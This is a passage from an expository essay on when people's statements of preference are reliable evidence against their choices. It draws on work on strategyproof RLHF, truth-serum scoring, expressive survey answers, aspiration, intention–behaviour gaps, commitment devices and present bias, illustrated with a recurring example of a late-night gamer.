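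They show that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's answers, becomes strategyproof as annotators' random errors disappear, provided that users ask the same mix of questions that annotators saw. This seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, but they studied methods that estimate what people value and then look for the best model, which gives annotators a reason to distort the estimates. The pooled model instead reproduces the split of opinion. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer one answer, the model behaves on average as if it gave that answer 60 per cent of the time. An annotator can then only push each split in the direction she likes, which she already does by answering honestly.

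### Rewarding honesty

A developer can discourage misreporting by rewarding accuracy if people's answers can be checked later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers a navigation company that asks drivers which of two traffic reports is correct. Drivers may exaggerate to gain influence, so the company later checks their answers against road sensors and gives more weight to drivers who were accurate. Hao and Duan prove that drivers then do best by answering honestly, and that the company's average loss per round shrinks over time. The loss doesn't shrink if the company uses the median of the drivers' answers, because the median never gives more weight to the most accurate driver.

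No sensor can show whether the gamer prefers sleep. In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honesty about such questions, the *Bayesian truth serum*. People give their own answer and also predict how many others will give each answer. Each answer then earns a score:

score = ln(actual share of people who gave it / typical predicted share)

An answer scores well if it is more common than the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of how common it would be. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

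This favours honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about others'. Suppose players know that either 70 or 30 per cent of them prefer sleep, and initially think both equally likely. A player who prefers sleep should then be 70 per cent confident that the higher figure is right, and predict that 58 per cent will say "sleep." A player who prefers games should predict 42 per cent. If the true figure is 70 per cent, the typical prediction is about 53 per cent, so "sleep" is more common than expected. These are the scores for someone who prefers sleep:

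| Her answer | If 70% prefer sleep | If 30% prefer sleep | What she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sleep" | 0.28 | −0.43 | 0.07 |
| "Games" | −0.43 | 0.28 | −0.22 |

She does better by telling the truth, and would even if she thought most people disagreed with her, as long as she thought others underestimated how many agreed.

The argument assumes that there are many respondents, that they start with the same beliefs about the population, and that those with different opinions draw different conclusions about the population from their own opinions. Respondents also have to expect each other to be honest. If all the others said the opposite of what they preferred, and predicted each other's answers accordingly, a respondent would do best to lie too. The scores would be the same as if everyone were honest, so, as with the reversed gamer, whoever interprets them has to assume that people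 are telling the truth.

MIT's *bayesian truth serum* lists applications to artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method mainly by asking people what they recognised. Recognition is convenient to test because researchers can include made-up items and catch people who claim to know them, but they can't detect an invented preference this way.

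The truth serum also works only if the score matters more to people than anything they could gain by lying. If players' answers will help decide whether the developer adds a compulsory bedtime, someone who dreads the bedtime may lie to prevent it, even if that means giving up a few points.

### Choices that send a message

A developer can't avoid strategic behaviour by watching what people do instead of asking them. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it, and analysed data from 657 of them. They told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Everyone had two five-minute listening sessions with randomly chosen songs, so nothing participants did affected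 what they heard.

Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second 6.4. A third group got no such information and fell in between.

People who expected personal recommendations also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They clicked more on controls such as pause and rewind too, though the instructions didn't mention them. Cen and colleagues take this as evidence that participants weren't just trying to please the experimenters.

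That explanation is harder to rule out for the instructions about likes and listening time. If people followed these instructions to get better recommendations, the instructions should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations. The researchers were surprised not to find strong evidence of such a difference. Participants may have brought habits from other music services, or some may have done what the instructions seemed to ask.

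In a survey afterwards, nearly half of participants said they try to influence algorithms in everyday life. Some keep separate accounts for different moods, and some ignore things they like to avoid too many similar recommendations.

Misreporting to steer an outcome is often closer to teaching than to lying. Someone who skips a song she enjoys gives a false impression of her taste but a fairly accurate one of what she wants to hear next week. A developer who treated the skip as a record of enjoyment would misread her. The gamer might also log off at eleven on the nights when her friend checks, because she knows he uses her bedtimes to decide about the router. He would then have the same reason to doubt her choices as her words.

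### Careless answers and strategic ones

When answers have consequences, people have a reason to answer carefully, as in the surveys about what they would pay, but they can also have a reason to lie. Both reasons are weaker in larger groups, where each answer has less effect on the result. If one of five teammates changes a report from 6 to 10, the mean rises by 0.8. If one of 1,000 people does so, it rises by 0.004.

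Methods that catch careless annotators can miss strategic ones. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to build checks into preference datasets to test whether answers reflect real preferences. Repeated questions would expose an annotator who clicks at random, but not one who pretends to dislike humour every time. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using known differences in quality between models to decide how much to trust each user's comparisons. A strategic user could pass this check by answering honestly when one response is plainly better and lying when the choice is close.

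Some procedures encourage people to answer carefully without rewarding them for lying, but each suits only certain decisions. For a choice between two options, a group can hold a binding majority vote. For a single setting such as the coach's harshness, it can use the median answer if preferences are single-peaked. In both cases, people should know that the result will take effect. For a long series of small decisions, a developer can follow one randomly chosen person's answer each time, so that every answer has a real chance of deciding the outcome.

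None of these works when a few people could suffer serious harm, because they ignore how much is at stake for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a method that maximises average welfare while keeping everyone above a minimum. It would protect the person who hates jokes about illness, but the developer would need to know how much she hates them, which gives others a reason to exaggerate their own dislikes. In such cases it may be better to look for evidence of harm that doesn't depend only on what people say.

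Lying is less of a problem when a decision affects only the person answering. A music service could let listeners say "I like this, but don't play more of it," so they wouldn't have to pretend to dislike a song.

The gamer's friend can also get an honest answer from her if he stops using it to set the app's price. Gary Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak described a procedure of this kind in 1964. The friend asks whether she would buy the app at each price from £1 to £10 a month, then draws one of those prices at random and holds her to her answer. Because the price is drawn at random, she can't lower it by understating the app's value. If she pretends that she would pay no more than £2 and he draws £4, she loses an app that is worth £5 to her.

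## Statements that express an attitude, an aspiration or an allegiance

A pollster rings the gamer and asks whether she agrees with the sentence "I value the environment more than economic growth." She says yes. She isn't lying to get something, as she might about the price of an app, because her answer changes nothing for her. But premise 4 of the argument for the override claim requires her to mean her words as a true report of what she prefers now, and she could be doing something else with them:

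- She may be *expressing a feeling*. She loves forests and oceans, and agreeing is a way to show it. She hasn't weighed them against anyone's wages.
- She may be *signalling to a group*. People she admires talk like this, and she wants to count as one of them.
- She may be *committing herself* to put the environment first from now on, and accepting that she will be at fault if she doesn't.
- She may be *declaring who she wants to become*. She knows that she cares more about her pay than about the climate, and she would like that to change.

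She could be doing several of these at once, and her answer might also be a true report. The pollster can't distinguish these cases from her "yes" alone.

### Feelings with a price attached

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, argue that people who say what they would pay to protect a species are mostly expressing an attitude. An attitude is a tendency to evaluate something favourably or unfavourably, and at its core is a feeling of some strength. An economic preference ranks one thing against another, whereas someone can have an attitude to a single thing considered alone. They describe any answer as

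X = A + S + e

where A is the feeling, S is whatever is specific to the question and e is error. They claim that A matters much more than S.

To test this, Kahneman and Ritov asked 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum about 37 public issues, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Each visitor either named a sum they would pay or used one of three rating scales, for importance, political support or the satisfaction of contributing. The issues ranked in much the same order by average sum as by rating, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.84. *Stated willingness to pay for public goods* (1993) reports a similar pattern for 16 issues. People in that study also offered slightly more to deal with a harm when humans had caused it, which is consistent with their offers partly expressing indignation.

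The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone with ordinary economic preferences would also pay more for what she considers important. Stronger evidence is that stated sums can barely change with quantity, which should matter to a buyer, and can change greatly with irrelevant figures. People offered about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds as to save 200,000. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that these people pictured one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and that the number had little effect on how they felt. In another experiment, people who first considered paying $5 to save 50,000 seabirds a year then offered about $20 on average, while those who first considered $400 offered about $143.

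One of their experiments shows that feelings about two things don't reliably predict how someone will compare them. People rated the importance of damage to coral reefs and of a rise in a cancer that affects the elderly. Among first ratings, made before people had seen the other problem, reefs scored higher, by 3.78 to 3.24. Among second ratings, made after people were told to consider both, the cancer scored higher, by 4.26 to 3.62. Their explanation is that people judge a reef by the standards of environmental problems until something makes them think of health. Similarly, the gamer may feel more strongly about the environment than about growth and still favour growth when she has to decide on a new factory.

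Stated payments did not reverse in this way. People who had seen only one problem still offered more for the cancer, an average of $69 against $45 for the reefs. This fits poorly with the view that payments and ratings express the same feeling, though dollar answers vary so much that the difference could be chance.

### Answers for an audience

*Social desirability* is people's tendency to give answers that others will approve of. Researchers can reduce it with a *list experiment*, which hides each person's answer. Suppose they show 500 people four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle," and ask how many are true of them, but not which. Another 500 people see the same four statements plus "I value the environment more than economic growth." If the first group's average is 2.1 and the second group's is 2.5, the difference of 0.4 means that about 40 per cent agree with the extra statement.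 If 60 per cent agree when an interviewer asks them directly, the other 20 percentage points probably reflect a wish for approval.

This works only if people count honestly and the added statement doesn't change how they respond to the others. The harmless statements must also rarely all apply to the same person, because anyone who answers "five" reveals that she agrees with the sensitive one. Hiding individual answers also makes the estimate less precise. If people's counts have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the 40 per cent is about 12 points, compared with 3 points for asking all 1,000 people directly.

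Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that the distortion was typically less than ten points. But list experiments remove only the pressure from other people. Someone who likes to think of herself as green will include the statement in her count even in private. In *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions*, Graham and Huber (2022) let people choose whether to answer extra questions. Sixty-four per cent chose to, and almost 80 per cent did when they expected political questions. Graham and Huber concluded that people were motivated more by internal factors than by a wish to be heard, though some may just have been curious.

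In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. Unlike the gamer's other possible motives, this one involves insincerity, but the speaker is protecting her reputation and may not want to change the decision.

Suppose all ten members of a gaming club privately dislike a pledge never to fly to tournaments. Two of them will object once one other person has. Of the other eight, one will object once two others have, another once three have, and so on up to nine. Nobody wants to be first, so the pledge appears to have unanimous support. If one of the first two becomes slightly braver and speaks up, the other joins in, and soon all ten are objecting, though nobody's opinion of the pledge has changed. An observer who had counted the ten earlier statements of support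 as ten people who liked the pledge would have been badly wrong, because all ten statements had the same cause, which was that nobody wanted to object first.

Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Pollsters later asked East Germans whether, a year before the peaceful revolution, they had expected it, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise. This fits his theory, but people would also have been surprised if many of them had really changed their minds that autumn, and nobody had a record of their private opinions to check which had happened.

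### Paying people for correct answers

Political scientists use the term *expressive response* for a survey answer that people give to support their side, usually meaning one they don't privately believe. To test for such answers, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, 2015) asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree, and offered some participants entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate if they answered correctly. The incentive reduced the average gap between the parties from 11.8 to 5.3 per cent of the scale. In a second experiment, the gap was 14.5 per cent without payment, 5.8 per cent with payment for correct answers, and 2.8 per cent when people also earned money for admitting that they didn't know.

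Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, doubt that this shows widespread insincerity. Close to half the answers in the last condition were "don't know," which the researchers counted as neutral. Without that option, some of these people might have sincerely guessed that their own party was right. The payments also didn't make answers more accurate, and most of the questions were about matters that partisans don't argue over much. When Peterson and Iyengar asked about more divisive subjects such as climate change and illegal voting, payment reduced the gaps by only about a third. Payment didn't reduce disagreements about COVID-19 at all.

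Attempts to discourage expressive answers about political rumours have had little effect either. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*, tried several methods on Republicans who said that Barack Obama was a Muslim and on Democrats who said that the government was involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The proportions giving these answers hardly changed. Graham and Yair (2023) concluded that most people who say the 2020 presidential election was stolen seem to believe it.

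Experiments around the 2024 US election produced conflicting results. According to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, the political scientist Matthew Graham paid people for correct economic predictions, which they couldn't look up, and found no evidence of expressive answers. In a separate experiment spanning the same election, economists found that payment cut the partisan gap in inflation forecasts by about 70 per cent. Across 44 American studies, payments and other treatments reduced partisan gaps by roughly a quarter on average.

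Some people certainly misreport what they believe. Schaffner and Luks (2018) showed people photographs of the crowds at two presidential inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Fifteen per cent of Donald Trump's voters picked his, which was plainly smaller, compared with 2 per cent of Hillary Clinton's voters. But if the gap between the two sides shrinks when people are paid for correct answers, that doesn't always mean their unpaid answers were insincere, because people may also think harder when money is at stake.

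Researchers can't test a statement like "I value the environment more than economic growth" by paying people for correct answers, because they have no correct answer to check responses against. Malka and Adelman found no convincing evidence that people misreport their attitudes on prominent political issues, but that is partly because the best test works only for questions of fact.

They also argue that an expressive answer can be informative even when it is insincere, because people act on the allegiance behind it. Bullock and colleagues found that unpaid answers were more closely related to how people voted than paid ones. Robbett and Matthews (2018) paid everyone for correct answers, but had some people answer alone and others decide by majority vote. The partisan gap was about 5 points among those answering alone and 13 among those deciding by vote. So the gamer's "yes" might help a pollster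 predict her vote on a carbon tax, even if she has never thought about what the tax would cost.

A woman who says that protecting the environment matters more than economic growth may be expressing loyalty to people she admires, in which case her statement might reveal much less about how she feels about the environment. Geoffrey Cohen (2003) found that American students' support for a welfare policy depended much more on which party they thought had proposed it than on how generous it was. Similarly, if the people she admires favoured growth next year, she might go with them. In that case, an AI system that took her words literally would be protecting forests for her when she mainly wanted to belong to the group.

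### Binding oneself

If the gamer is committing herself, the question of whether her statement is accurate doesn't quite apply. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between committing and describing in *Intention* (1957), with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the man has made a mistake in his shopping. Someone who avows a value may likewise be making up her mind, while her listener expects a report of what she already prefers.

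This matters for premise 5 because when a choice conflicts with a commitment that still stands, the choice is the mistake, at least by the speaker's own standard. Many people may find the override claim attractive because they have commitments in mind. But that standard depends on what the speaker undertook to do and doesn't show what she prefers. She can also change her mind, and she might do so by staying up late or booking a cheap flight.

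Making a commitment can change behaviour, so a statement that was false when it was made may become truer afterwards. Baca-Motes and colleagues (2013) asked hotel guests at check-in to commit to being environmentally friendly during their stay. Guests who made a specific commitment and received a pin to wear were over 25 per cent more likely to hang up at least one towel for reuse. But reusing a towel takes almost no effort, and other people could see the pin, so the result doesn't show that people would keep a commitment if it meant giving up a pay rise. An answer to a pollster is an even weaker commitment, because the respondent hasn't promised anything specific to anyone she will meet again.

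### Trying to acquire a value

Someone may also say that she values the environment because she is trying to value it. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this *aspiration*, and in her book of that name (2018) she asks how it can be rational. If this person already cares about the environment in the way she hopes to, she has nothing to aspire to. If she doesn't, it is unclear what reason she could have for trying to.

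Callard describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. She can't yet hear what is good about it, so its value can't fully move her. She may motivate herself by thinking about her grade or imagining herself as a cultured person, but she would feel that something had gone wrong if she ended up with only the grade. Callard says that she acts on a *proleptic reason*, which combines something she cares about now, which gets her to class, with the value she expects to appreciate later. She already grasps that value dimly, which is why she treats her present reason as a stand-in.

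An aspirant therefore differs from an ambitious person, who already knows what he wants and is trying to get it, and from someone who wishes to be different but does nothing about it. The gamer's remark to the pollster may be aspirational if she starts learning the names of local birds and finds it a little dull, but it probably isn't if she does nothing.

Research on personality gives this distinction some support. Hudson and colleagues (2019) followed 377 students who wanted to change traits such as shyness. Over 15 weeks, the students could accept small weekly challenges, such as saying hello to a stranger. Those who completed more challenges changed more in the direction they wanted, but accepting challenges without completing them made no difference. The students rated their own traits, so some may have reported the change they hoped for. Becoming less shy also isn't the same as acquiring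 a value. Still, the result suggests that observers should check whether people act on an aspiration before treating it as a forecast.

### The person or her successor

Suppose the gamer tells an AI assistant that manages her savings that she values the environment more than economic growth. The assistant could move her money to a fund that avoids oil companies and earns her £300 a year less. If she was reporting her preferences, she might want this. If she was expressing an aspiration, she would still rather have the £300, and the assistant would be acting on preferences she hopes to develop but may never have.

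Callard's account connects the gamer more closely to her future self. Callard holds that an aspirant's efforts make sense in light of the person she is trying to become, so the earlier self looks up to the later one as the standard. On this view, an assistant that ignored the aspiration would leave out something that already motivates the gamer. But it would also misunderstand her if it acted as though she had already become that person. The student in the music class, for example, is trying to change her taste but hasn't asked anyone to take away her pop records.

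A further problem with acting for the successor is that an assistant can help to create her. If it showed the gamer nothing but films about dying reefs for a year, she might well end up grateful for the £300 she had lost. Her gratitude would be poor evidence that the assistant had been right, because a year of films about factory closures might have made her equally grateful for the opposite decision. Callard's account offers some protection, since aspirants acquire their values through their own work. The assistant could offer the gamer a walk with a bird-watching group, or put £20 a month in the greener fund and ask her in the spring whether to continue. She would then give up little for an effort she had chosen and could stop.

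### Noise, or part of valuing

An economist who wants to know how people would trade clean air against income has good reason to discount statements like the gamer's. If nearly everyone says yes regardless of what they would choose, researchers can learn almost nothing about the choice from the answer. On this view, such statements are noise, and researchers should correct for them or ask about something more specific.

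Other people think this misunderstands what it is to value something. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2010) argues that valuing a thing involves believing that it is valuable, being open to various emotions about it, and being disposed to treat it as a source of reasons when deciding what to do. Someone can meet these conditions and still often choose something else. If the gamer takes cheap flights but feels guilty about them, defends the railways in arguments and thinks she should make up for each flight, she values the environment. An observer who recorded only her bookings would miss this. Her commitments and aspirations would also be evidence of it, even though they predict her bookings badly.

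Scheffler's conditions for valuing something require more than saying that one values it. A person who says she values forests but feels nothing when one burns doesn't meet them. An observer would therefore have to look at what upsets her and what she counts as a reason before treating her statement as evidence.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the sentence "I value the environment more than economic growth." Feeling, endorsing, committing and aspiring can all support "I value the environment." They give little support to "more than economic growth," since someone can care deeply about both without having worked out how much of one she would give up for the other. The override claim depends on that comparison. An assistant that asked the gamer "Is that how you decide now, or how you would like to decide?" might learn which kind of statement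 she had made, but it would still have to ask her about the £300.

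## When people act against what they say

On Monday the gamer tells her friend, "I'll be in bed by eleven tomorrow." At midnight on Tuesday she is still playing. Suppose the first four premises of the argument for the override claim hold, so that she wanted to sleep, knew it, said so clearly and meant it. Her friend still needs premise 5, that when her statement and her choice conflict, the choice is the mistake.

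Psychologists have mostly studied conflicts between what people say and what they do by asking people what they intend to do and checking later whether they did it. The *intention–behaviour gap* is the extent to which people fail to do what they intended. Researchers can easily record that someone didn't follow through, but that doesn't show whether the person should have.

### How often intentions fail

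The psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier meta-analyses, covering 422 studies, in *Intention—Behavior Relations* (2002). The average correlation between people's intentions and their later behaviour was 0.53, so intentions accounted for about 28 per cent (0.53 squared) of the differences in behaviour between people. The other 72 per cent can be a misleading measure of the gap between intentions and behaviour, though some researchers use it as one. If everyone exercised exactly half as often as they intended, the correlation would be 1, even though everyone fell short of their intentions.

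Counting failures is more informative. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the cross-section*, describe the usual measure:

gap = people who intended to act but didn't / everyone who intended to act

*How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (2013), a review of ten studies, found that 46 per cent of people who intended to be physically active weren't. Sheeran had earlier found failure rates between 26 and 57 per cent for condom use, cancer screening and exercise. But people who didn't intend to do these things rarely did them. In the 2013 review, they made up 23 per cent of the sample, and only about one in eleven of them became active. For effortful and respectable activities, then, people's intentions predict their behaviour much better when they don't intend to act than when they do.

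Newer figures vary with the method. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies of exercise. *From Intention to Enactment* (2026) reports a gap of only 35 per cent among 1,670 students, but it compared their intentions with how active they said they already were, and people who already exercise can easily say they intend to.

Correlations also can't show that intentions change behaviour, since a habit of running could produce both the intention and the run. Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) therefore combines 47 experiments that strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than 75 per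 cent of untreated people on intentions, but higher than only 64 per cent on behaviour. Stronger intentions may not account for all of the change in behaviour, because a programme that makes people want to exercise may also teach them how.

All of these figures compare people with one another, but the gamer's friend wants to know about one person on different days. Jekauc and colleagues cite studies in which between half and 71 per cent of the variation in exercise intentions came from changes within individuals over time, so someone's intention on Monday may be a poor guide to their intention on Tuesday.

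### Asking about one thing and observing another

Some apparent conflicts arise because researchers ask about one thing and observe another. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), Ajzen and Fishbein described any behaviour by its action, target, context and time. The gamer plays (action) a ranked match (target) at home (context) at midnight on Tuesday (time). "Sleep matters to me" specifies none of these. They found that attitudes predicted behaviour well only when the measures of attitude and behaviour matched at least in action and target.

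*The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (2021), a later review by Ajzen, Fishbein and others, describes eight studies that asked about both general attitudes and attitudes towards a particular behaviour. Attitudes towards the particular behaviour correlated 0.54 with what people did, and general attitudes only 0.13.

Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, show how the match improves as the question becomes more specific. They asked married women for their attitudes and checked two years later who had used the contraceptive pill:

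| What the women evaluated | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Using them in the next two years | 0.57 |

A woman who approved of birth control but didn't take the pill may have used another method or wanted a baby. In either case, she didn't act against her values, so there is no need to assume that her statement or her choice was a mistake.

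Researchers can also improve the match between attitudes and behaviour by observing more behaviour. For *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure* (1976), Weigel and Newman measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a town, then gave them various chances to act on those attitudes over eight months. Attitudes correlated only 0.29 on average with single actions, but 0.62 with an index of all the actions. So one cheap flight is weak evidence of whether the gamer values the environment, and her friend should look at a wide range of her actions. But the index only ranks people by how green they are. It doesn't measure how much money any of them would give up.

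More specific questions narrow the gap between what people say and what they do, but they don't close it. A woman might say on Monday, "I'll be in bed by eleven tomorrow," and still stay up past eleven on Tuesday, even though her statement specified both the action and the time.

### Five explanations for a broken intention

Her friend can't judge whether Tuesday's choice was a mistake until he knows why her statement and her choice differ. There are at least five possibilities:

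| Explanation | What would favour it | What he should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Weak will | She regrets it the next day and tries to prevent it from happening again | Her choice was probably the mistake |
| An obstacle | She goes to bed once he removes the obstacle | Her choice doesn't show what she prefers |
| A changed mind | She defends staying up, and still does the next day | Her earlier statement is out of date |
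| A mismatched question | A more specific question gets an answer that fits what she did | Her statement and her choice may both be right |
| A statement never meant as a report | Her answer depends on who is listening, and breaking her word doesn't surprise her | He should ask in another way before he overrules her choice |

The last row includes the person who says what she aspires to want. The table is only a guide, because each observation is just more behaviour that has to be interpreted.

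People may fail to do what they intend for reasons as trivial as forgetting. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) describe an experiment in which 8 per cent of healthy young people forgot an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24 per cent forgot when they were also attending to something else. People are much more likely to act if they decide when, where and how they will do so. Across 94 samples, such plans had an average effect size of 0.65 on whether people achieved their goals. If naming a time and place is enough to make someone take her vitamins, she probably wasn't skipping them because she preferred to. However, a plan may work as a promise and not just as a reminder. In one study, asking people to commit to returning a survey worked as well as asking them to plan it.

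Changes of mind also explain a good deal of the gap between what people say and what they do. In another study, students were asked twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation. Intentions correlated 0.58 with how often students later said they had studied among those whose intentions had stayed fairly stable, but only 0.08 among those whose intentions had changed more.

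Weak will is harder to tell apart from a changed mind. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton describes weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily, and argues that temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires. If the gamer's friend asks her at midnight, she may sincerely say that one more match is worth it. Her regret at seven supports weak will as the explanation, but by then the pleasure is over and she is tired, so she may be undervaluing the match as badly as she undervalued sleep at midnight.

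The psychologist Donald Campbell suggested in 1963 that many conflicts between words and deeds are only apparent, because one is easier than the other. In the early 1930s, Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, over 90 per cent of those that replied said no. Campbell thought the proprietors were prejudiced enough to refuse in a letter but not to someone's face. Similarly, the gamer may want sleep enough to say so but not enough to leave a match.

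If Campbell is right, people who say yes and then don't act should have weaker attitudes than those who say yes and follow through. Ajzen and colleagues tested this in 2004 by asking people to contribute to a scholarship fund, first hypothetically and then with real money. Those who agreed only hypothetically were just as favourable towards contributing as those who also paid, so Campbell's explanation doesn't cover every case.

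### Choosing to restrict later choices

The best evidence that a choice was a mistake may be another choice the same person makes, such as using a *commitment device*, an arrangement that makes it harder or more expensive to do what she expects to be tempted to do. If the gamer pays for a lock that keeps her off her router from eleven until seven, the purchase supports her statement, because she would have no reason to pay for fewer options if she expected to choose well.

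In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Ariely and Wertenbroch let students set their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty for lateness. Students could hand in work early anyway, so the safest choice was to set every deadline on the last day, but many chose earlier dates. In another study, people proofread three texts for money. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, followed by those who set their own, and those with a single final deadline found the fewest. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people recognise their tendency to procrastinate but only partly correct it.

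Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the proofreading study and found that deadlines had a negligible effect on performance. The replication appeared in 2026 in the same journal as the original. This weakens the claim that deadlines help, but people may still want a restriction that turns out to be useless, and the fact that they want it is the evidence for their statements.

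Experiments with larger stakes suggest that some people do want to restrict themselves. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or balance of their choosing. It paid no extra interest, yet 28 per cent opened one, and after a year average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in a control group. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account whose contents would go to charity if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Eleven per cent signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months.

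Most people refused both offers. Some may have cared less about saving or quitting smoking than they said, while others may have doubted that the account would work or worried about needing the money. Accepting such an offer isn't proof of good judgement. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John let people choose their own savings plans and penalties, and 55 per cent defaulted and lost money.

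A deeper objection is that a commitment device only shows one self restraining another. The Monday gamer prefers that the Tuesday gamer sleep, and she happens to act first, but at midnight the Tuesday gamer might pay just as much to open the lock. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1983), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed the harder case of a woman who asks her doctor beforehand to withhold anaesthetic during childbirth, even if she begs for it. Many people would hesitate to say that the doctor should follow her earlier request, since she understands the pain better once she is in it.

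The gamer's friend can compare the gamer's two selves. If the gamer supports the lock most of the time and opposes it only for an hour around midnight, the lock looks less like one self unfairly coercing the other. It would also matter if her midnight self never tried to stop her from sleeping on later nights. These are sensible reasons to favor the lock, but giving more weight to the preference she has more often, or in a calmer mood, is a normative assumption.

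### When economists overrule choices

Economists often represent this kind of conflict with *present bias*, a tendency to multiply the value of everything that isn't happening now by some number β below 1. Suppose a late match is worth 7 to the gamer and the tiredness it causes the next day is worth −10. On Monday, both are in the future, so she weighs 7β against 10β and plans to sleep. At midnight on Tuesday, she weighs 7 against 10β, and plays if β is below 0.7. The same numbers produce both her statement and her choice. To judge what is best for her, an economist must still decide whether to keep β in the calculation. Many set it to 1, which makes sleep the better option, as she planned.

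Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish the preferences that would explain someone's choices from her *normative preferences*, which represent her actual interests. They list five conditions that make the two more likely to differ:

- She accepts a default instead of choosing actively.
- The decision is complicated.
- She has little experience of it.
- Someone is marketing one of the options to her.
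- The costs and benefits come at different times.

Retirement saving meets most of these conditions. In an American survey by Choi and colleagues (2002), 68 of every 100 employees said they saved too little. Of these, 24 planned to raise their contributions in the next few months, but only three had done so four months later. Leaving a contribution rate alone takes no decision, so it is weak evidence that the others were content with their rate. The gamer has plenty of experience with late nights, but her next match may start automatically, the game's maker sends her offers, and the tiredness comes later. Beshears and colleagues treat self-reports as one of six sources of evidence about people's normative preferences. The others include active decisions and the choices of people who have had time to learn, so what someone says is evidence of what they prefer, but it isn't conclusive.

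Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, are more reluctant to overrule a choice. They describe each choice by the options available and the conditions in which someone chooses, such as the time of day. These conditions shouldn't affect what the options are worth. Bernheim and Rangel rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

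Suppose the gamer can stop at eleven, at two or at five. She chooses eleven when she sets the lock in advance and two when she decides at midnight. She never chooses five if either of the others is available. On this approach, eleven and two are both better for her than five, but neither is better than the other. Her friend would have grounds to stop her from playing until five, but not to send her to bed at eleven.

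Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard a choice on evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and walk in front of a car. If the game hides the clock and the gamer thinks it is midnight when it is half past one, her friend can set aside her choice to keep playing, and sleep may rank first in the choices that remain. He can use her statement "I thought it was midnight" as evidence of the error, but not "I'd rather sleep," which states a preference that her choice contradicts.

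This approach protects people from helpers who treat any choice they dislike as a mistake. But it often gives no answer where people most want one, and a friend who gets no answer still has to either leave the router on or switch it off.

### Users with two conflicting systems

Social media companies usually choose what to show by predicting engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, and so treat behaviour as a sign of what users want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan examine what goes wrong when users have inconsistent preferences. In their model, a user's impulsive system sometimes keeps her on the platform after her reflective system would have stopped.

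In a simplified version, the gamer opens a video app. The first five clips are worth 3 each to her, but each subtracts 1 in lost sleep, for a net value of 10. After that, the clips are worth nothing and still subtract 1. Each time she could stop, impulse makes her watch another with probability p, so on average she watches p/(1 − p) clips too many.

| Probability of watching another | Clips too many | All clips watched | Value to her |
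|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 6 | 9 |
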